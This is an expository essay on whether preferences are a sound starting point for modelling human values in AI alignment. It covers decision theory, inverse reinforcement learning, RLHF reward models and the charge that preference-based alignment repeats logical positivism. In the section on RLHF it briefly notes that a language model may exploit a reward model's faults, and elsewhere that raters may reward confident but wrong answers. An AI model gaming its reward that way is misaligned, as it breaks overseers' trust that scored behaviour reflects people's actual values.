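# Whether preferences are a sound starting point for modelling human values in AI alignment

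## What preferences are and how alignment uses them

Researchers in AI alignment try to make artificial intelligence systems act reliably in accordance with human values. "Values" is vague, and training a machine requires a definite target, so many of them work with preferences instead. A preference ranks one option above another. Researchers collect preferences directly or infer them from people's behaviour, give the options numerical scores that fit those preferences, and train a system to achieve higher scores.

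Whether preferences are a sound starting point is disputed. Critics hold that a person's preferences come from her reasons and values, so a theory should start with those instead. Some add that starting with preferences repeats an error of the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s to 1950s who tied the meaning of factual statements to their verification by observation. Defenders answer either that preferences are a useful model or that they are real states of mind, to which the comparison with positivism does not apply. Both sides use the same formal tools, mostly from economics and decision theory.

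### The preference relation

Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats such a statement as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it is Ana's own evaluation and doesn't imply that coffee is the better drink, and comparative because she could prefer coffee to tea whether or not she likes either.

The basic formal relation is weak preference, written A ≽ B: by this person's lights, A is at least as good as B. Two more relations follow from it. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both hold. Decision theorists usually require two properties of the relation:

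- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Real people's preferences may violate completeness or transitivity. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. This gap in her preferences is different from indifference, which would mean she ranks the two outcomes equally. To illustrate a failure of transitivity, the encyclopedia describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

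The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, so a dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps and collect ten cents each time. The argument assumes that each swap is always worth some payment to her, however much she has already lost.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

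A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent a person's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If Ana ranks coffee over tea and tea over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Her ranking alone does not settle whether she likes tea nearly as much as coffee or barely more than milk, which matters when she has to choose between options that involve risk.

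In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a way to set utilities using gambles. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the procedure. We can give milk a utility of 0 and coffee a utility of 1; these choices are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. We then offer Ana either tea for certain or a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and milk otherwise, and vary p until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.8, tea has the same utility as the gamble's expected utility, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

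The procedure works only if her preferences over gambles meet certain axioms. Completeness and transitivity are two of them. The textbook lists three more:

- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages the gamble has.

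Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all of these conditions if and only if she ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms, and it does not prove that people have such preferences. If Ana is badly allergic to milk, she may prefer coffee to tea but choose tea over every gamble that carries any chance of milk. Her preferences then violate continuity, and the procedure cannot assign a number to tea. The theorem also does not establish that people ought to satisfy the axioms, which is a separate claim about rationality and needs its own defence.

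Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that, in theory, the theorem justifies machine learning designers in compressing preferences into a single score. In his *Lecture 8* he adds that essentially none of its conditions hold in practice, since people's preferences drift while they label data, depend on how the interface frames the question, and can be intransitive when the material is complex. If he is right, the theorem does not guarantee that a single score can represent those preferences. A fitted score may still predict people's choices well enough to be useful, but designers would need to test whether it does.

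### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training adjusts it so as to increase its total reward. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. This is a narrower object than a utility function, because the worth of a whole course of events has to break down into a sum of step-by-step rewards:

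U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward function R. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should weigh desirable things against each other.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well and looks for a reward function that this behaviour would maximise. Abbeel and Ng treat the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features of the situation, which for a driver might be speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. Later versions usually allow for mistakes. The common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that a person makes choice c with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and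 as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty the method still has. A function that gives zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Their rule of thumb was to select the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

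### From comparisons to a reward model

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate. A person cannot show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but can recognise a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. The contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds over an average pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict which clip they preferred, and the system trained to increase the predicted reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as the backflip.

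Developers of language models follow the same plan in three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes from a statistician's point of view. They first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. Next they ask raters to compare the model's answers, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. The penalty is there because a language model under strong pressure to score well may exploit the reward model's faults. Newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

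The step from comparisons to scores usually goes through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer A. The fitted difference d = r(A) − r(B) must then satisfy 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 0.75, which gives e^d = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 and d = ln 3, or about 1.10. The data determine only this difference, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as 101.10 and 100. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

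The formula also predicts preferences between answers that nobody has compared. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, and 75% prefer B to a third answer C, then A's score is 2.20 higher than C's and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. If a test found that only 60% did, no set of scores would fit all three percentages, and the fitted scores would only approximate them.

Collecting preferences and fitting a function to them loses a good deal of information. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a rater compares two answers to a question about who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the other, which the rater prefers, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The label records only which answer the rater preferred, not whether the rater wanted accuracy, completeness or caution. Information was also lost when Christiano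 and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare but left those pairs out of the data. The fitted function therefore ranked every clip against every other, even where the contractors could not.

The scores also don't capture disagreement between people. The 75% figure could mean that everyone picks A three times out of four, or that three quarters of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. The difference in scores is 1.10 in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons produce one score rather than a neutral "human preference", and that this score depends on who the raters were and how the fitting procedure combined their answers.

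### Three readings of "preference"

So far, the word "preference" has covered several things at once. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference in the mathematical sense is only an ordering of two options, which can be interpreted in at least three ways. It can mean a disposition to choose one option over the other, liking one more, or a judgement that one is better all things considered.

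Ana's evening shows how these readings can conflict. Offered coffee or tea, she is disposed to take the coffee, and she also likes the taste better. But she has to be up at six and coffee keeps her awake, so if someone asked her, she would say that tea was the better choice tonight. "Ana prefers coffee" is therefore true if it refers to her disposition or her liking, but false if it refers to her judgement. On a more disciplined evening she takes the tea, and the sentence is true only of her liking.

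The methods above do not all measure the same kind of preference. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from choices, as does the economists' notion of revealed preference, which took shape under positivist influence. In RLHF, a rater follows instructions about what counts as a good answer and reports a verdict, often a hasty one, that may have little to do with what she enjoys reading or would pick for herself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against treating such labels as ground truth, noting that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

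### Three ways of taking preferences as basic

A theory treats something as basic if it takes that thing as given and uses it to explain other things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as "ontologically, epistemologically, or normatively basic", and these are three separate commitments.

The ontological one concerns what values consist of. On this view, Ana's values are just her rankings, including her ranking of coffee over tea. The opposing view is that she cares about sleep, taste and her friend's company, and ranks coffee over tea because of these.

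Preferences are epistemically primitive if they are the evidence from which an observer learns what a person values. The observer might accept that deeper concerns lie behind her preferences and still hold that he can learn about those concerns only from what she chooses or says she would choose.

The normative sense is about what makes an outcome worth pursuing. For example, a household robot might have to decide which drink to bring Ana. If preferences are normatively primitive, her preference for coffee makes coffee the right thing to bring, without any appeal to her pleasure or health. Someone who denies this can still justify bringing coffee by saying that she will enjoy it or that the decision is hers.

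The computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* shows how these combine in practice. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, that the machine should begin uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The first principle makes preferences normatively primitive for the machine. Under the third, the evidence is behaviour, so preferences themselves are the evidence only if they are understood as dispositions to choose. Neither principle implies that values consist only of preferences.

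### The four theses of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and their co-authors Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton use four theses to define an approach they call "preferentist". In the last two theses, a "principal" is a person on whose behalf a system acts.

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
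2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system with a single human principal is aligned if it acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system with several principals is aligned if it acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

They present these as a cluster of views and do not claim that every alignment researcher holds all four, but they judge that most approaches assume at least two. The theses are logically separable. The first is a claim about how people behave, and it could be true of Ana even if a good assistant should sometimes bring her tea. Someone could also accept the third and reject the fourth because they think there is no acceptable way to add up the preferences of people who disagree.

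An objection to, or a defence of, one thesis or one sense of "primitive" may therefore not apply to the others. So we need to ask in which sense, if any, preference-based alignment can justifiably take preferences as given.

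## The charge that preference-first alignment repeats logical positivism

The logical positivists wanted to base factual knowledge on reports of observation, which they hoped people could accept regardless of their other beliefs. The attempt failed, largely because such reports turned out to depend on theories. Critics who compare preference-based alignment with positivism suspect that preferences have the same problem. They argue that researchers treat preferences as neutral data, even though nobody can identify a preference without already assuming a good deal about what the person believes and values.

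### What the positivists and operationalists held

Logical positivism began with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who gathered around Moritz Schlick in the 1920s. A. J. Ayer made its ideas famous in English with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The positivists held that a statement has factual meaning only if some possible observation would help to show whether it is true. They exempted statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried". "There is ice on Mars" passes this test, but they dismissed statements that fail it, such as "The Absolute is perfect", as meaningless rather than false.

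Several positivists therefore looked for a base of simple observation statements, such as "the pointer is at 5", that could settle disputes about everything else. They never agreed on what these statements were like. Otto Neurath, a member of the circle, argued that scientists might have to revise even these.

Value judgements seemed to fail the verification test. Two people can agree on every observable fact about a theft and still disagree about whether it was wrong, so no observation seems able to verify "that was wrong". Ayer concluded that someone who says this is expressing disapproval and says nothing true or false. Schlick took a less extreme view, treating ethics as the part of psychology that investigates what people value and why.

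Operationalism came from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts, even though the numbers match wherever both methods can be used. Bridgman tied each term to a measuring procedure, whereas the positivists required only that a whole statement have some observable consequence. One problem with his doctrine is that someone who defines intelligence as the score on a certain test cannot then ask whether the test measures intelligence well.

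Few philosophers or psychologists now accept logical positivism or its counterpart in psychology, behaviourism, which defined states of mind in terms of observable behaviour. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two reasons for their decline. First, a statement in a successful theory often has observable consequences only when combined with other assumptions, so it cannot be tested on its own. Second, psychologists struggled to explain the behaviour of even simple animals without mentioning inner states such as goals and perceptions.

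### From pleasure to consistent choice

Economics links logical positivism to alignment. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, summarises the standard history before challenging it. The British economists of the 1870s treated utility as an amount of pleasure, so one basket of goods might give a consumer 20 units and another 25. By the early twentieth century, introspection was no longer respected as a scientific method, and a theory based on inner feelings looked insecure. Eugen Slutsky wrote in 1915 that economics had to become independent of psychological assumptions. Economists had changed their minds about what counts as an observation. Hands points out that this was more than a conversion to empiricism, since John Stuart Mill had been a firm empiricist and had defended introspection.

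Vilfredo Pareto dropped measurable utility and kept only a scale of preferences, on which a consumer ranks baskets of goods as better, worse or equal. John Hicks and Roy Allen credited him with this in 1934, when they rebuilt the theory of demand with indifference curves, each of which joins baskets the consumer likes equally. Lionel Robbins welcomed the change because it rid economics of the last traces of the psychology of pleasure.

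Paul Samuelson thought that traces remained. In 1938 he proposed to do without utility altogether and to build the theory on a condition that purchases themselves must meet. Suppose coffee costs £2 a packet and tea £1. Ana buys four packets of coffee and two of tea, for £10, when she could have had two of coffee and four of tea for £8. A month later the prices have swapped. She now buys two of coffee and four of tea, again for £10, although her old basket would have cost only £8. Each basket has beaten the other at a time when she could afford both, and Samuelson's condition rules this out. In symbols, where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p:

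If a consumer buys basket x at prices p when a different basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), then at any prices p′ at which she buys y, x costs more than y (p′·x > p′·y).

The condition doesn't mention what Ana wants or feels. Samuelson later named the approach "revealed preference". In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to cover chains of several baskets, and showed that a consumer who meets the stronger version buys as if she were maximising a utility function. Utility thus returned to the theory, but only as a summary of consistent purchases.

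It is doubtful that much of this history belongs to logical positivism. Pareto died in 1923, six years before the Vienna Circle published its manifesto, so his distrust of psychology must have had older and looser sources. Robbins fits the label worst. Mongin (2000), in *La methodologie economique au XXeme siecle*, places him among the apriorists, who held that economics starts from principles that are certain before any test. Robbins also gave weight to introspection, and his method had no real place for refuting theories.

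Mongin describes Samuelson as an avowed disciple of logical positivism, but adds that economists sometimes distorted positivist and Popperian philosophy in curious ways when adopting it. Samuelson's writing supports this. In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), he demanded "operationally meaningful" theorems, by which he meant hypotheses that data could conceivably refute. This requirement is much weaker than Bridgman's doctrine and closer to the view of Karl Popper, who proposed refutability as a rival to the positivists' test. Hands questions the whole story of an escape from psychology. He thinks economists were willing to use psychology but objected to the kind that psychologists were then offering.

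So the ancestry is real but mixed. An argument from positivism has to show that a particular positivist mistake recurs in alignment.

### Who draws the comparison

No alignment researcher seems to have published this argument in full. The closest are a handful of forum posts about the same problem, most of which don't mention positivism. The three parallels below are therefore a reconstruction that combines these posts with older objections from philosophy and economics.

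In one of the posts, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, who works on how an AI could learn human preferences, claims that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. People instinctively interpret one another in much the same way, and he thinks this is why the interpretation feels like plain fact. Gordon Worley replied in the comments that he and Armstrong disagreed about which model of reality would be useful, not about reality itself.

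In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Worley suspects that theories of preference describe human values at the wrong level of abstraction. He treats preferences as statistical regularities in what an agent does, which mostly come after decisions rather than cause them, and values as whatever goes into the process that produces decisions. His best guess is that values are valence, roughly how good or bad something feels, and he concludes that they should be studied through neuroscience. One commenter replied that the same criticism applies to Worley's account, because the decision process is also a pattern that an observer finds by choosing a level of description. Moving from preferences to the brain, on this view, still depends on theory.

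Charlie Steiner comes closest to the language of the philosophy of science. His series *Reducing Goodhart* takes its name from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Steiner rejects the usual assumption, when the law is applied to AI, that people have a definite set of true values which the machine's measure fails to match. He regards inferring values as theory-laden, because an observer must first decide which physical system counts as the person and what to do when that person says different things on different days. In the closing post, *Goodhart*, he concludes that we can compare inferred values only with other inferred values. He still favours value learning, but wants a machine to learn how people wish to be modelled and to avoid pushing the world into states where reasonable models of them diverge.

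### Describing a choice

The philosopher N. R. Hanson illustrated how observation depends on theory by imagining two astronomers at dawn. Tycho Brahe, who believes that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Johannes Kepler, who believes that the earth turns, sees the horizon fall away. They could agree that the gap between a bright disc and a dark line is growing, but each would need further theory to use that as evidence about which body is moving.

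Choices raise the same difficulty. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest leaves the largest piece of fruit in the bowl. She would make the same choice whether she disliked large pieces or wanted one but thought it rude to take it.

Observing more choices can make the puzzle worse. Suppose her rule is never to take the largest apple. She takes the small apple when offered a small and a medium one, but the medium when a large one is added. If we infer her preferences from these choices alone, she prefers small to medium the first time and medium to small the second, so she fails Samuelson's kind of test even though she followed one sensible rule throughout. Sen used such cases to argue that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them to the person's aims.

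An economist can repair the inconsistency by treating "the medium apple when it is the largest" and "the medium apple when a larger one is left" as different options, which the chooser may rank differently. This works only because we know about the chooser's manners. Without such a reason to stop, we could keep redescribing options until no choices conflicted, and no behaviour would count as inconsistent. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* describes a similar dilemma. A general preference for cake over cookies can lead to intransitive rankings, while a preference for cake "at this precise moment" is a poor guide to what the person would want tomorrow.

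The same thing happens when developers collect preferences to train a model, because a label does not record the rater's reasons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. They also cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people choose differently when they read that an operation has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate. An analyst who writes down "chose the operation" in both cases has already decided that the two descriptions present the same option, though the people choosing did not treat them that way.

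This parallel counts against treating choices as neutral evidence, but it does not make them worthless. Physicists rely on instruments that they can read only by using theory, and they make progress by stating that theory and testing it. Alignment researchers could likewise state and test their assumptions about manners, instructions and framing. They would then have to defend those assumptions, and could no longer present the resulting values as coming from the data alone.

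### Desires, beliefs and umbrellas

The behaviourists hoped to translate each statement about the mind into a statement about behaviour. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach explained in 1957 why this would not work. A belief leads to a particular action only in someone with suitable desires, and vice versa. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market. If Johnson arrived early and waited there for a shower, his behaviour showed that he expected rain, but only to someone who knew that he wished to get wet. Most people who expect rain try to stay dry. Any translation of "he expects rain" into behaviour therefore has to include what he wants, and a translation of "he wants to stay dry" has to include what he believes.

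We can put the point in the terms of inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs Ana 1 unit of utility, getting wet would cost her L, and she thinks rain has probability p. Taking the umbrella gives her −1 and leaving it gives an expected −pL, so the advantage of taking it is pL − 1. With the Boltzmann model and β set to 1:

P(takes umbrella) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(pL − 1)))

Suppose we watch her on hundreds of similar mornings and she takes the umbrella on 38% of them. Solving the equation gives pL ≈ 0.5. She may think rain very unlikely (p = 0.05) and hate getting wet (L = 10), or think it an even chance (p = 0.5) and hardly mind (L = 1). Watching her on more such mornings would give a more exact value for pL but would never separate p from L. An assistant deciding whether to book her a taxi when a downpour is certain needs to know L, and the two possible values differ by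 a factor of ten.

Here we took β as known, but in practice researchers must estimate or assume it too. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a related result about separating preferences from rationality.

Defenders of utility theory have an answer that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. They assume a theory that links beliefs, desires and choices, and use it to work out several unknowns together instead of translating one mental state at a time. In von Neumann's method of measuring utility with gambles, for example, the experimenter tells people the odds and assumes that they believe them and maximise expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that such assumptions are not suspicious, because scientists can measure a hidden quantity only by assuming something about how it relates to what they observe.

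That answer seems right, and it limits Chisholm and Geach's objection. They refute the view that a desire is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour. A researcher who treats desires as hidden causes, and infers them with a theory of how people think, can agree with them. This position is close to mentalism, the view that preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices. According to the same textbook, the economists who relied on choices also had a sound point. If someone gets out of bed, the claim that her desire to stay there was stronger makes no sense without an explanation. Behaviour remains our main evidence that one motive outweighs another.

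### Preferences beyond criticism

Robbins held that economics can help people who disagree about means, because evidence bears on which means will work. If they disagree about ends, he wrote in 1932, it is a case of "thy blood against mine". In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam traced this attitude to the positivists' treatment of value judgements and argued that the attitude no longer had philosophical support.

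Putnam argued that scientists make value judgements, though not moral ones, when they prefer theories that are coherent, simple and plausible. Observation alone can't settle which theories deserve testing, or which to accept when several fit the data, so scientists rely on these judgements. If value judgements were beyond reason, he argued, the choice between theories would be too. He also pointed to words such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once and are hard to split into a factual part and an attitude. If he is right, we can argue rationally about ends as well as means.

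Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that expected utility theory provides no way to judge whether a preference is acceptable. Someone who wants her colleague to fail can satisfy every axiom. The theory lets us criticise her for ranking outcomes in a circle, but not for spite. An alignment method that relies on the theory alone will treat her spite as one more preference to satisfy.

Some alignment researchers have presented this neutrality as an advantage. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2018 paper in which Jan Leike and co-authors called their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people could supply enough feedback. *The Specification Trap* (2025) responds to such claims by distinguishing facts from norms. A preference ranking records which output a person clicked in a certain context. A model that learns to predict those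 clicks has learned a description of people's choices, and it takes a further argument to show that anyone ought to act on it.

Still, people can take preferences as given and also think they are open to criticism. A waiter may think a customer has ordered badly but bring her the dish because the decision is hers. Researchers who want AI to defer to people's preferences often have a similar reason, which is a moral view they can defend. The third parallel therefore applies to those who give no reason for deferring, or who think deferring avoids taking a moral position.

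A project that collects data to learn what people value resembles Schlick's ethics more than Ayer's, because Schlick thought questions about what people value had factual answers. Putnam's problem still arises for Schlick's approach, but only later, when someone asks whether people are right to value what they do.

### Who defines preferences by choices

Smart and colleagues trace RLHF and direct preference optimisation to the economists' theory of revealed preference. Even if this history is accurate, it refutes neither method. Chemistry grew out of alchemy without keeping the alchemists' errors. The argument from positivism works only if people in alignment now hold the mistaken doctrine. For the first two parallels, that doctrine is that a preference is nothing more than a choice.

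Even economists who define preferences by choices may have a defence against the charge of positivism. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke separates several broadly positivist doctrines and rejects most of them. He keeps the doctrine that economists' statements about preferences are shorthand for statements about choices, which he argues has independent support and entails none of the doctrines he rejects. An economist could write "Ana prefers coffee" to mean only that she would choose it, and still believe that Ana has feelings and that some value judgements are true. The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he repeats his view that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable", and that preferences in economics are and should be a person's overall comparative evaluations. Several philosophers have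 challenged him, so the matter is not settled even in economics.

Clarke's defence is also less useful to alignment researchers than to economists. For an economist who wants to predict how much coffee people will buy, a summary of their choices may be enough. Alignment researchers want to know what a machine should bring about. As Armstrong explains, they attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, and an attribution that predicts well may be a poor guide to doing so. The shorthand reading does not explain why a machine should try to produce more of whatever people have tended to choose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises this problem for revealed preferences in particular, and adds that they are reliable only for choices people actually face. A powerful AI might face many decisions that people have never had to make.

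Alignment researchers who define preferences by choices are harder to find than one might expect. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. Preferences dominate in these papers, but researchers can use them as a stand-in while holding different views of what preferences are. The coding question had two options, "revealed preferences" and "prescribed principles", so a paper that treated preferences as states of mind would probably have been put in the first group. The sample also leans towards preference-based work, because the reviewers drew it from papers that cite four influential ones, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. In addition, 79% of the papers did not define or describe values at all, so most of these researchers may have no settled view that the charge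 could apply to.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes the usual assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. People who hold this assumption think that values are something beyond the preferences that manifest them. If they are mistaken, it is because they trust preferences too much as evidence of values.

Inverse reinforcement learning also distinguishes preferring an option from choosing it. Under the Boltzmann model, picking the option with lower utility is an error, which would be impossible if preferring an option just meant choosing it. Recommender systems come closer to the definition the critics have in mind. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers in many papers in that field try to show users the items they are most likely to engage with, and presume that these are the ones users find most rewarding. A designer who presumes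 this cannot register that someone who watched a video for an hour wishes she hadn't.

### Reward models as measuring instruments

Developers may reject operationalism in principle and still work as operationalists. The usual way to test a reward model in RLHF is to set aside some of the raters' comparisons and see how many it predicts correctly. This measures how well the model predicts raters' clicks, but not whether the clicks reflect anything the raters care about, and a larger test set of the same kind would not help. *The Specification Trap* adds that developers then freeze the reward model and optimise against it, so until they retrain it, the system gets no further input from the people whose judgements it learned from. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's assumptions that any preference or goal can be quantified and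 measured. In such a process, "people prefer A" comes to mean in effect that A would win more clicks on this form from these raters, which is the kind of definition Bridgman proposed.

Developers do not talk like strict operationalists, however. They add a penalty to keep a language model from exploiting the reward model's faults, which makes sense only if the reward model is supposed to track something and can get it wrong. This reply is fair but incomplete. If developers detect the faults by asking raters for more comparisons, they are correcting the reward model against the comparisons without examining the comparisons themselves.

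Ghafouri and colleagues borrow from psychometrics the distinction between a construct, the thing a researcher wants to measure, and an indicator, the response she records. An operationalist can't make this distinction, which matters because behavioural scientists have found many cases where the indicator doesn't match the construct. When the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times, the correlations on some issues were so low that many respondents seemed to have had no opinion to report. In experiments, people have chosen A over B in a direct comparison but given B the higher rating on a numerical scale. On Bridgman's principles, these results don't conflict, because choosing and rating are different operations and so define different concepts, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to know which answer people prefer.

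Ghafouri and colleagues use consistency to judge which responses deserve trust. They argue that a genuine preference should tend to persist over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does and fit with her related attitudes. In two existing sets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistency was systematic, so it did not cancel out as more raters were added, as random errors tend to. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

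These figures show that the results depend heavily on whose responses developers count. They don't establish that the filtered verdicts are correct, because a rater can be consistently careless or prejudiced. They also aren't grounds for rejecting every use of human feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one answer is clearly better than another, raters probably have stable preferences and the comparison captures them. The problem is worst for questions of harm, political neutrality or appropriateness, where alignment depends most on getting people's values right.

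Consistency checks also miss consistent misreadings of the criteria. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers next month and under any wording. Her preferences are genuine and stable, but they aren't about what the developer meant to measure. For such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods, including statistical comparisons between groups of raters and interviews about how raters understood the criteria, which would mean asking raters for their reasons.

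## The case that reasons and values come before preferences

The critics want to start from whatever underlies people's preferences, but they disagree about what that is. Their proposals range from considered reasons to signals in the brain.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose Ana and Omar each have the same two job offers. A firm in a distant city would pay £52,000, and a local charity would pay £40,000. Both prefer the charity. Ana wants to do worthwhile work and thinks the charity offers it. Omar finds the jobs equally dull, but his father is ill and lives nearby. The firm then offers to let them work from home. Omar switches to the firm, because he can now earn more without leaving his father. Ana still prefers the charity.

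Their rankings of the original offers were identical, so nobody could have predicted from the rankings alone that the two would disagree about the new one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that unless we know why someone holds a preference, we are unlikely to extend it to new options in ways that person would endorse. They conclude that researchers should study how people construct preferences from reasons and values. They use "reasons" broadly to include a desire to avoid pain, a judgement that a film is artistic enough to be worth watching, and a commitment to a certain career.

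The same problem arises in law. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, recalls that American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, with no upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have allowed them to sue every airline that flew over. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed reasonable because it harmed landowners little and made air travel possible. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not what they wanted it for, could not have worked out that the new rule would seem reasonable.

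Designers of reward models can partly answer the critics. A reward model scores an answer from its content, so it can score answers that nobody has compared, and its scores depend on an implicit guess about what the raters were responding to. But a model fitted to the original job choices could reflect either Ana's reason or Omar's, because both fit those choices perfectly. More comparisons would help if they included cases, like remote work, where the two reasons lead to different choices. The critics' argument is strongest for situations unlike any in the training data.

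It also doesn't follow that people construct their preferences from stable values. If someone forms a preference on the spot, the wording of the question may partly shape it, as it did when people read about survival rates or mortality rates.

### Thick concepts

Putnam's example "cruel" is what philosophers call a thick concept, and many reasons involve concepts of this kind. Someone who calls a colleague honest, for example, usually means it as praise but also implies that the colleague tends to tell the truth. Beauty, humour and health are also thick concepts. "Good" and "preferable" are thin, since almost anything could be good or preferable.

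One way to fit such concepts into a utility function is to treat each as a weighted feature. An answer might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for style, and the function would combine the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much to recommend this, but they think it assumes too easily that people can always trade one value against another. They also think it oversimplifies the concepts, because nobody can measure helpfulness as directly as a camera measures brightness. To judge whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought her closer to it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with what the field already knows.

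The main difficulty with building on thick concepts is that people disagree about how to apply them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. The system's instructions to be helpful could justify giving her the answers, refusing so that she learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. People may also reject a concept altogether. Someone who sees nothing admirable in chastity will not use "chaste" as praise. A system that learns thick concepts from human language therefore learns some people's version of them.

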